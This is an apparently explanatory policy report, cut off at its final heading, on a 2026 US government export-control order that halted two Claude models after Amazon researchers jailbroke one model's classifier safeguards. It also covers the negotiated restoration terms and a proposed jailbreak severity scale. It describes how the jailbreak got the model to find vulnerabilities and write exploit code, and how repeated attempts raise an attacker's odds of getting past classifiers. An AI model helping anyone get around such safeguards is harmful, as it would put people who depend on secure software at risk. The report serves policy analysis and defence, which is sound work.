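# Intervention standards negotiated between one AI developer and its government

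## What an intervention standard is and how a state can halt an AI model

An intervention standard sets out when a state may halt or restrict an AI model already in use, what evidence and procedure the state needs, and how the model can return. A halting order is any order that forces a developer to withdraw or restrict a deployed model, whatever law the government relies on. States have had comparable rules for cars, medicines and aircraft for decades. For AI models, the issue became practical in the United States on June 12, 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the AI company Anthropic to keep foreign nationals away from its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The company and the government then negotiated the models' return, which raises the question of what happens when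 a state works out its intervention standard with a single developer instead of writing one for the whole industry.

### The five parts of a standard

A complete intervention standard has five parts:

1. The trigger is the event or finding that permits the state to act, such as a given level of danger.
2. The evidence is what the state must show, how certain it must be, and whose tests count.
3. The decider is the official or body with the power to act, together with anyone who must agree first or can overrule the decision later.
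4. The measure is what the developer then has to do, from repairing a flaw while the model stays online to withdrawing it altogether.
5. The path to restoration is what the developer must do or promise before it may offer the model again, and who checks.

An American car recall has all five. The trigger is a safety defect, such as a brake line that cracks. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety agency, gathers complaints, crash reports and test results, hears the manufacturer's answer, and decides. It can order the manufacturer to notify owners and fix the defect for free, and dealers may not sell new cars with the defect in the meantime. Once a mechanic has replaced the faulty brake line, the dealer may sell the car. Manufacturers start most recalls themselves, knowing what the agency could otherwise order. Any carmaker can look up the rules before it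 builds a car.

If an intervention standard is missing a part, officials may still be able to act, but outsiders cannot predict when they will. A scale for rating how dangerous a flaw is becomes a trigger only when someone sets the score at which the state may intervene. A developer's promise to repair the flaw is part of the path to restoration and does not change the trigger.

### How export law reaches a single AI model

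Lutnick used export control, the body of law that limits sending goods, software and technology abroad or to foreign nationals. The main statute for civilian technology, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, directs the President to control exports of items under American jurisdiction. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this under the Export Administration Regulations. Under *Authority of the President* and the section after it in the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Commerce keeps a list of controlled items, requires licences for them, attaches conditions, and can suspend or revoke licences. Those sections do not let him take a product off the domestic market. He can stop a model from reaching foreigners, which shuts it down for everyone only if the developer cannot tell foreigners from other users.

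The usual way to control a new item is to publish a rule that adds it to the list. The Act also has the Secretary tell persons that they need a licence, "either individually by specific notice" or by amending a regulation. Exporters call the individual notice an "is informed" letter. It goes privately to one company and takes effect at once. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* recounts that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, often ahead of broader public restrictions. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. He also testified that the Anthropic letter went through no interagency review (S&P Global, 2026).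 The Act says the Secretary acts "in consultation with" the heads of those three departments, which is a weaker duty than obtaining their agreement, and Kessler's account suggests that this duty requires little in practice.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two grounds Lutnick cited. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Act, on interim controls for emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation, section 744.22(b), under which BIS can require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with military-intelligence users in countries of concern such as China and Russia. The second ground fits poorly because Commerce applied a provision about particular countries to every foreign person, which Mayer Brown calls "without precedent". The requirement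 ran "until further notice", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic, because of the "deemed export" rule. Under this rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, an engineer in California who gives a controlled design to a Canadian colleague is treated as exporting it to Canada, unless the colleague is a lawful permanent resident of the United States.

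Whether typing a question into a hosted model involves any "release" of technology is much less clear. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, separates three things that Commerce might be controlling:

- The model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, are the cleanest fit for export law. They never leave Anthropic's servers, though, so a control on weights would touch some of the company's staff and none of its ordinary users.
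- The model's outputs might qualify, since the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack could meet that definition.
- Access to the running model is the broadest target and the hardest to defend. BIS advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and in January 2026 the House passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to extend the law to remote access.

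Lutnick's letter named the models themselves and did not single out any kind of output. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers Commerce's best argument, which is that access gradually leaks the technology through distillation, because a rival can ask a model enormous numbers of questions and train its own on the answers. The essay responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from the machine-readable version of a program, yet the regulations do not treat showing that version to a foreigner as a deemed export. This is a good reply based on the wording of the regulations, but a company that wants a judge to hear it faces a separate obstacle.

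### The exemption from ordinary procedure

The Administrative Procedure Act requires most federal agencies to publish a proposed rule and take comments before adopting it, and it lets courts strike down decisions that are arbitrary or contrary to law. Congress exempted functions under the Export Control Reform Act from most of these requirements. The exemption, in section 4821(a) of the U.S. Code, covers sections 551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706 of title 5, which include both the comment procedure and court review. The two exceptions concern penalty proceedings, so a company can demand a hearing if Commerce wants to fine it but not if Commerce tells it to stop exporting.

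The previous export statute had the same exemption but encouraged public comment. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, since repealed, stated Congress's intent that Commerce issue controls as proposals open to public comment wherever practicable. Section 4821 has no such clause. It requires the President to notify two congressional committees before amending the regulations, but that requirement doesn't cover a letter to one company, because the letter doesn't amend them.

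Section 4817, the first of Lutnick's two grounds, directs the government to identify emerging and foundational technologies through an interagency process that includes a notice and comment period. The interim controls it permits are for technologies identified this way, so a challenger could argue that Commerce skipped a step Congress required.

The challenger would still have to overcome two decisions on the Act that the federal appeals court in Washington issued in July 2022, both against the companies that sued. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo*, a Chinese textile company contested its place on the Entity List, the government's export blacklist. Judge Katsas (2022) held that such a plaintiff can bring only an "ultra vires" claim, which alleges that the agency acted wholly outside its powers. The plaintiff must show that Congress has not expressly barred all review, that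 no other route to court exists, and that the agency plainly broke a specific, clear and mandatory statutory prohibition. In *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*, Judge Millett (2022) quoted an earlier description of such a suit as "essentially a Hail Mary pass" and added further deference on matters of national security.

Katsas also doubted that a court could hear, on this basis, a complaint that an agency had broken its own regulations. The strongest objections to the June letter (the mismatch over countries and the meaning of "release") are largely about regulations, so Commerce could be wrong on both points and still win.

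Some challenges are still possible despite the exemption. *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* (Vivian Dong, 2026) points to challenges based on plain statutory commands, such as the Act's ban on charging fees for licence applications, and to those based on the Constitution. In a separate dispute, *Anthropic v. DOW* (2026), a federal court accepted Anthropic's constitutional claims that the Pentagon's measures against it, including its designation as a supply-chain risk, were unlawful retaliation for speech and denied it due process. The court also found the designation arbitrary and capricious, but the exemption rules out that kind of finding in an export case.

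Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with developers in Canada, sued over the June order within two weeks, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Act. One of its arguments concerns "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from economic sanctions. Section 4813(b) bars Commerce from using the Act to control anything the sanctions law protects, unless the President makes a special determination. The Harvard essay, by contrast, treats export law as having no such limit. Legion can therefore cite a statutory prohibition, though whether a hosted AI model counts as informational material is an open question.

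The export power clearly defines two of the five parts and barely addresses the others. The decider is the Secretary of Commerce, and the measure is a licence requirement, with criminal penalties for wilful breach. The trigger is a phrase such as "unacceptable risk", and neither the Act nor the regulation sets a test that a model could pass or fail. Kessler testified that Commerce had evaluated the risks, and he said the work was done in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's body for testing AI models. But no provision obliges the Secretary to consult CAISI or publish its findings. For restoration, the company can apply for a licence. Congress asked for prompt decisions, with reasons for any refusal, and set a non-binding goal of 30 days, but it did not specify what a developer must fix.

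### Other powers

The other American tools are narrower or do not exist yet. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the President can block dealings in which foreigners have an interest, but only after declaring a national emergency, and he cannot restrict informational materials. A 2019 executive order on communications technology also relies on emergency powers, but it targets imports from foreign adversaries. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue unfair or deceptive business practices, but it must prove its case before imposing a final order on an unwilling firm. The Pentagon can refuse to buy from a supplier, but the supplier's public product stays on sale. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that a split appeals panel allowed the Pentagon to exclude Claude from its supply chain.

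President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026 invited developers to show the government their most capable models before release, but it disclaimed mandatory licensing. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that such licensing would need a statute. Two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July, as DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) reported. If passed, the bill would let the federal cybersecurity agency order developers to install the means to throttle or shut down their systems, according to an opinion piece in CyberScoop. European law has its own provisions for restricting or recalling a model.

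### Three ways to fix the rule

A government that wants a clearer standard than the export statute supplies can write one into several kinds of document.

A consent decree is a settlement that a government and a firm write together and a judge enters as a court order. It binds only those parties, and the court can punish a breach as contempt.

A developer writes its own voluntary commitments, sometimes after long talks with officials, and they bind only that developer. No court or agency enforces these commitments directly, but a government with other powers over the developer can use them to penalize it for breaking one.

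An industry code sets rules for all firms of a certain kind. Firms, a regulator or both write it. It binds only the firms that sign it, unless a legislature has given it legal force, in which case it binds them all. A regulator or a trade body enforces it, though sometimes no one does.

The Commerce Department already settles with individual firms under its export powers. Before FedEx sued the department, it settled a dispute over 53 alleged violations by paying $500,000 and agreeing to outside audits of its export compliance. It also waived its right to contest the agreement in court, so a firm can give up even the narrow judicial review that Congress left it.

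### A rule for one firm and a general rule applied to one firm

A rule can be general even if it applies to only one company when it is introduced. Suppose Commerce required a licence for any model that scored above a published level on a published test of writing attack code, and only one model in the world scored that high. Every other developer could run the test before release to find out whether its own model needed a licence. If a second model later scored above that level, Commerce would have to apply the rule to it or explain why it had not. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft in a similar way, approving one design at a time under standards that apply to every manufacturer. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) uses aircraft certification as one template for approving AI systems.

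The June letter named two models but set no threshold for intervention. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Under a general rule, that would look like unequal treatment, and a competitor or a court could say so. But a letter to one firm provides no common measure for comparing the cases.

One-firm rules do have advantages. Officials can act within hours and respond to a particular flaw before anyone knows enough to write a sensible threshold. Mark and Scher themselves worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow for AI. A one-firm rule may also become the basis for a general one. Mayer Brown suggests that once Commerce knows which technical features concern it, it could publish them in a temporary category of the control list, where all developers would see them.

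At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks objected that the government was making major policy through private letters instead of transparent rules that apply equally to everyone. Kessler said he expected more rules on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, but did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". When asked what would make the next developer cooperate, he said the industry had learned that BIS could restrict a model's spread if its developer bypassed the voluntary process in the June executive order. Other developers have to plan around that power without knowing what level of risk would lead Commerce to use it.

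## The June 2026 shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and the terms for lifting it

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9, 2026, and switched both off that Friday night. Both use the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) rates Mythos 5 above every other model at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, and above all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for using such models in cyber defence. Fable 5 was for everyone else, and its safety depended on how well its safeguards kept ordinary users from reaching the model's hacking abilities.

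Classifiers are among the most important safeguards. They are smaller AI systems that screen a conversation and stop the model from answering when a user seems to be asking for help with a cyberattack. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, because a user who gets slightly past the classifiers should still reach only harmless tasks.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of dangerous tasks. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations spent thousands of hours before the launch looking for a universal jailbreak in Fable 5 and found none. Anthropic still expected people to find narrower jailbreaks,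 and said at launch that perfect resistance was probably impossible.

### From the Amazon report to the order

What the government knew beforehand is in dispute. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had notified officials several times of the June 9 date and heard no objection. Two days later, Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that it had explicit approval to deploy Fable. An administration official replied that the company knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway.

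On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to warn that users could jailbreak the new models. Amazon is a business partner of Anthropic and a major investor in it. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", without providing details. The deadline passed with the models still online. At President Trump's direction, Lutnick told Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, by phone that a letter imposing export controls was coming, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

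Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. He required Anthropic to apply for a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, explained how to apply, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. He did not say why the restriction was necessary, News Times reported, citing a copy that Bloomberg had seen. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

### Why a limit on foreigners became a shutdown for everyone

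Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so if it had kept Fable 5 running for Americans, it would have broken the order each time a foreign user gained access.

Anthropic knew each Mythos 5 partner organisation by name, but that did not establish each user's nationality, because those organisations employ foreigners too. When Lutnick later allowed some of them to use the model again, he had to exempt their foreign staff expressly, along with Anthropic's own. Anthropic's other models stayed online throughout.

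Lutnick apparently intended this result. A US official told Axios that when Amodei read the letter and realised the models would have to go offline, he called Lutnick back, and Lutnick told him that was the goal. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had already argued that officials wanted to block Fable for Americans too and used export law to do it. If the official's account is right, Lutnick used a limit on foreigners' access to get a domestic withdrawal that he had no power to order directly.

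### The dispute over the evidence

Amazon's researchers had found prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic mentioned only the vulnerabilities, which it described as few, minor and already known. It mentioned the exploit code in a fuller account on June 30.

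Over the following two weeks, Anthropic tested whether other models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried on the exploit, at least eight in total, produced the same demonstration, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only routine defensive work inside the safety margin and exposed nothing unique to Mythos.

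If those tests are right, an attacker could have got everything in Amazon's report from other models already on the market. But Anthropic ran the tests and had a stake in the result. The tests also covered only what Amazon's researchers had obtained, so a more persistent user might have got further with the same technique.

Anthropic made the same argument to officials before the order but did not persuade them. The officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities, Fortune (2026) reported. David Sacks, the administration's former AI and crypto czar, argued that it is hard to call a bypass anything but serious if it lets someone operate a cyberweapon, according to Tom's Hardware.

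Anthropic compared what the jailbreak had produced with what other models could produce, while the officials looked at how powerful the model behind the safeguards was and took any gap in them as a sign that more could leak out. To settle the disagreement, someone would have had to test whether the jailbreak could get help that only a Mythos-class model can give. A US official told Axios that the government had run its own tests, but did not describe the results.

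Outside security experts mostly sided with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had received the Amazon report from Anthropic, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained. She said defenders need AI models that can do this kind of work. On June 14, over a hundred security specialists, some of them from Adobe and Nvidia, signed an open letter urging the government to lift the order. According to ABC News' *Trump administration urged to ease restrictions on Anthropic AI models* (2026), they wrote that the Mythos models were good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks but "not uniquely good at these tasks". They also warned that removing the best defensive tools would help America's adversaries, since Chinese models were only months behind.

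The experts' letter is weaker support for Anthropic than it first appears. Anthropic does say that Mythos 5 is uniquely good at these tasks, and restricts access to the model for that reason. It defended Fable 5 by saying that the safeguards blocked access to those abilities. Moussouris's judgement is more relevant to the dispute because she had read the report.

Two second-hand accounts describe what the government's testers thought. Anthropic writes that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, examined both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". A US official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) had found Anthropic's initial changes inadequate, which prompted further fixes. Neither account includes the finding reported in the other, but both could be true, because safeguards can be very strong overall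 and still fail against one particular technique.

### The government's reasons

Officials gave several explanations, many of them anonymously.

Sacks said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly imposed the controls after he refused (Fortune, 2026). Sacks also denied any link to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had at first refused to do anything and said the issue was not real, but a source close to the company denied that it had refused to resolve the problem. Anthropic may have rejected an immediate withdrawal but been willing to work on a fix, which would explain some of the disagreement.

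An administration official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as national security threats because their capabilities did not surpass the bar that Mythos had set. The official said any model at or above that level would have to go through the administration, so that it could make sure the government's own national security systems were ready.

A third explanation concerned China. The White House said it had first threatened Anthropic with export controls a couple of weeks before the shutdown, after learning that a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), the organisation was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications provider. A source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked the access without needing a threat.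 Semafor also cited a person who said suspicion of Chinese access contributed to the June order. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised the subject when discussing the jailbreak.

Officials also complained that Anthropic had failed to "honor" the June 2 executive order, although the order made participation voluntary. One source told Axios that if nobody could make the models impossible to jailbreak, the solution might be a change of attitude.

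Each explanation implies a different rule for the next model. If the jailbreak was the trigger, repairing it should end the shutdown. If the trigger was Mythos-level capability, a repair would not be enough, because it would leave the model just as capable. If the concern was Chinese access, the developer would need to vet customers better. If the problem was Anthropic's attitude, a developer could not test for it before release. The government eventually accepted a repair and promises of cooperation, which fits the complaints about the jailbreak and Anthropic's conduct better than the capability argument.

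Members of Congress also asked Commerce to list every legal authority it had relied on, in a June 18 letter posted by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process for emerging technologies before it acted.

### How the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on June 15, and the company sent engineers to Washington. Tom Brown, a co-founder, helped lead the talks because he could discuss the models' behaviour in detail with government specialists. Officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns, according to Fortune (2026). The NSA, the Treasury, the national cyber director and the White House science office took part in the technical discussions.

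Anthropic's main repair was a new classifier, trained to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the few remaining cases the model's answer may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledged this but gave no figure, so outsiders cannot weigh the gain in security against the lost usefulness.

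The 99% figure covers one technique, not variations on it. A determined attacker can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried a hundred times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse across them, so the true risk could be much lower.

When the classifier blocks a request, Anthropic tells the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5 in Anthropic's own tests. If the company is right about the evidence, the repair did little to change what an attacker could obtain for this task. The repair would matter much more if officials were right that the technique could have given access to Fable 5's stronger abilities.

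Lutnick allowed a partial return on June 26. In a letter to Brown, he wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the more than 100 American companies and government agencies on an attached list. He cited "significant progress" and said Commerce had evaluated "diversion risks", the export control term for the danger that a product reaches the wrong users. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him reserving the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed.

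The letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place, so the model with fewer safeguards came back first, while the one Amazon had jailbroken stayed offline. Lutnick was limiting who could use the technology, and he could do that quickly for a list of known organisations. Fable 5 was for the general public, so its return depended on the safeguards.

On June 30 Commerce lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to the American organisations approved on June 26 and said it was still coordinating with the government on access for its other partners, at home and abroad. The government thus kept a say in who could use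 Mythos 5 after the licence requirement ended.

### The restoration terms

Lutnick set out the government's version of the terms in his letter of June 30, which Reuters saw. According to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, he wrote that he was lifting the restrictions after Anthropic agreed to:

- detect and address security risks proactively;
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
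- report any malicious activity to the government.

He added that Commerce could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments.

Anthropic published its own version the same day, in four parts:

1. It will give designated government partners early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. The partners can run their own tests before broad release, with help from Anthropic's technical staff.
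2. When it finds significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, it will quickly investigate them, notify the government, and share the new safeguards for independent testing. It will also share its threat reports before publication and join the vulnerability clearinghouse created under the June 2 executive order.
3. It will set up dedicated teams to work on shared government priorities, and provide computing power for government testing and research.
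4. It will work with the government and other companies towards a shared, voluntary security and evaluation standard for frontier developers.

Both versions cover cooperation and reporting, but they differ in scope. Lutnick's reporting term covers any malicious activity, while Anthropic promises to report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. That difference could be large for a product with hundreds of millions of users. Lutnick mentions protocols for future models without limiting which ones, while Anthropic offers early access only to models that advance the frontier in sensitive areas and does not say who decides which models qualify.

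Anthropic's list is more specific about what the government will receive. It includes early access, staff and computing power, which do not appear in Lutnick's terms as Reuters reported them, although "protocols" could include early access. Only Anthropic's list includes work on an industry standard. Lutnick's terms include a duty to address security risks. In its four commitments, Anthropic promises investigation, notification and the sharing of new safeguards, but sets no deadline for a repair. Elsewhere in the same post, the company says it will begin deploying preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe class of jailbreaks and is creating a team to monitor reports around the clock.

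The versions also differ on what happens if Anthropic doesn't keep its commitments. Lutnick made them a condition of keeping the models online. Anthropic described its list as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and mentioned no penalty. Anthropic could therefore lose its ability to offer the models without a licence if it breaks a promise that looks voluntary in its post but that Lutnick counts as one of the commitments.

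Neither version sets a required block rate or a maximum false-alarm rate for the classifier. Neither places any duty on the government, such as giving notice or showing its evidence before it acts again.

### The result against the five parts of a standard

The statute already named a decision-maker and a measure, but it left open the trigger, the evidence and most of the process for restoration. The negotiations could have filled those gaps.

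The terms did not set a clear trigger for another intervention. On the day the shutdown was lifted, Anthropic wrote that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act" on a jailbreak. It presented a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, but did not propose a score at which the government could intervene. Under Lutnick's terms, the government could act again if circumstances changed, which could mean almost anything, or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. The second ground is somewhat more useful, because Anthropic knows what kind of conduct to avoid. But the duty to address security risks has no deadline or minimum severity. Anthropic expects people to keep finding jailbreaks, and officials could treat any that it had not yet fixed as a breach.

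The terms also leave largely open what evidence the government needs for another shutdown. The government acted on a report from another company and, by Anthropic's account, had given Anthropic only verbal evidence by the night of the order. The judgements of CAISI and the NSA counted in practice during the repairs, but the terms do not specify whether the two agencies must run tests before the next shutdown, how certain their findings must be, or whether Anthropic may see and respond to them.

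Lutnick signed all the letters, so he was the legal decision-maker, but it is less clear how many other people had to agree. The president directed the original order, and a US official told Axios that various agency heads gradually approved Anthropic's changes before the release. A developer that satisfied Commerce might still have to satisfy several other agencies, and the reported terms include no appeal if one of them objects.

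In June the government applied the measure in two forms, a licence requirement for every foreign person and an exemption for a list of approved organisations. A milder first step would give the developer a fixed period to repair a flaw while the model stays online. Sacks says the administration offered Anthropic a choice between fixing the problem and withdrawing the model, but Anthropic's source recalls a demand to take both models down within 90 minutes. The June 30 terms do not specify which of these a developer should expect next time.

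The negotiations mainly clarified how a developer can get a model restored. In the one example on record, the developer blocked the reported technique, government testers rejected its first attempt and accepted a later one, and the developer promised continuing cooperation. Another company could learn from this what kind of work to offer, but not how good the repair has to be, because the government did not publish the standard for passing.

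### Whether the two sides have since agreed on a threshold

Axios reported that Anthropic and officials were already discussing a broader, formal policy framework in June, to deal with national security concerns before a model's release. The June executive order also gave agencies until August to create a process for assessing models' cyber capabilities. Anthropic had said from the first night that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". On June 30 it asked for regulation that applies equally to every frontier developer.

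By early October, Anthropic had warned investors in its prospectus for going public that similar government actions could occur in the future and could seriously harm its reputation whatever the outcome, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies routinely list such risks, so Anthropic might have given the same warning even if it had privately agreed with the government on a threshold for intervention. But a threshold that limited the risk would have mattered to investors, and the reported passages do not mention one.

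## Turning a severity score into a trigger for government action

In early July 2026, just after Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a fuller draft of Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), its scale for rating jailbreaks. It is developing the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Project Glasswing partners so that companies and governments can describe a jailbreak's risk in the same terms. CJS borrows from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams have used for nearly two decades to rate software flaws from 0 to 10. A rating like this, if the US government adopted it, could fill much of the gap that the June negotiations left in the trigger.

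### How the scale works

The scale has five levels. CJS-0 is for information only, and CJS-1 to CJS-4 run from low severity to critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. To find the level, a reviewer scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have, such as vulnerability scanners and public exploit kits. It runs from 0 to 4. A 4 means that the model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up an expert, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score drops if the attacker needs expertise to tell the model's good answers from its bad ones.
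- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores 0.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and prompting skill an attacker needs to turn the technique into a working attack. A technique that succeeds on the first prompt scores high, and one that takes many skilled attempts scores low.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

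The reviewer adds up the four scores and converts the total into a provisional level. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes published examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4. A harmless demonstration of SQL injection, which involves entering database commands into a web form, rates CJS-0 because common tutorials already teach it.

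Two rules can override the total. If capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. A reviewer may also raise the provisional level but never lower it. Anthropic's listed reasons for raising it include a single very dangerous output (such as a new critical flaw in widely used software), a weakness that will take a long time to repair, and a jailbreak that becomes more severe when combined with others. Reviewers may also raise the level for other reasons.

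Discoverability counts towards the severity score, so a jailbreak's level can rise when someone posts it online, even though the model has not changed. That makes sense for a developer deciding what to fix first. But if the government used the same score as a trigger, a leak alone could cause a shutdown, and developers would have another reason to keep reports confidential.

### The Log4Shell examples

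Anthropic uses a real flaw, Log4Shell, to show how capability gain depends on timing. The flaw was in Log4j, a free logging tool built into a lot of software, and became public in December 2021. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to record a specially written line of text.

Anthropic imagines three cases in which someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find the Log4Shell flaw. The model does essentially the same thing in each. Two cases are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could find the flaw then, so they get the more severe ratings. In the third, a present-day model finds it. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak rates CJS-0.

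In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, identifies the same difficulty in setting thresholds for cyber risk, since a capability considered advanced today may later be routine defensive practice.

A moving baseline is reasonable if the question is whether one jailbreak makes attackers more capable. Withdrawing a model does little good if criminals can get the same help from a Chinese model that anyone can download. But the baseline also includes other companies' AI models, so one company's careless release can lower the severity score of a jailbreak of any other company's model. If five developers released equally powerful models with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of any one of them would add little to what the other four already offered. Each jailbreak could score near zero even though attackers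 had become far more capable overall.

A government could reduce this problem by publishing a list of tools and models for comparison and updating it on fixed dates. Developers would then know the baseline before release. Officials could also leave out American models they had the power to restrict, since those models may not stay available.

### The Amazon report scored twice

Anthropic found that weaker models could reproduce everything in the Amazon report that led to the June shutdown. Based on that finding, the jailbreak scores 0 for capability gain, which ends the scoring and gives it a rating of CJS-0.

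Another reviewer might give it a 1. The reviewer might compare Fable 5 with conventional scanners instead of other AI models, and decide that the exploit code saved an attacker some work. Or the reviewer might ask whether the weaker models could find the flaws as quickly and reliably as Fable 5, a harder test than whether they could find them at all.

With a gain of 1, the other axes count too. Breadth should be above 0, because the technique found several vulnerabilities. Discoverability could be 0, because Amazon took its findings to Anthropic and the government instead of publishing them. The score for ease depends on how much skill and how many attempts the prompts required. The table assumes a 1 for breadth and a 2 for ease.

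| Axis | Anthropic's comparison | A stricter comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 | 1 |
| Breadth | Not scored | 1 |
| Ease of weaponization | Not scored | 2 |
| Discoverability | Not scored | 0 |
| Total | Scoring stops | 4 |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-1 or higher |

A one-point disagreement about capability gain therefore changes the total by four points. The difference could be even larger. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recounts reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken Fable 5. If they found the same technique independently, it was easier to discover than a score of 0 implies.

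The scale would not have settled the June dispute, because the two sides disagreed about the comparison that determines the first score. It would have narrowed the argument to which tools give an attacker the same help, a question testers could investigate. Anthropic does not explain whether reviewers may raise the level of a jailbreak rated zero. If they may, officials could have accepted Anthropic's test results and still rated the jailbreak as serious.

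### What the scale lacks as an intervention standard

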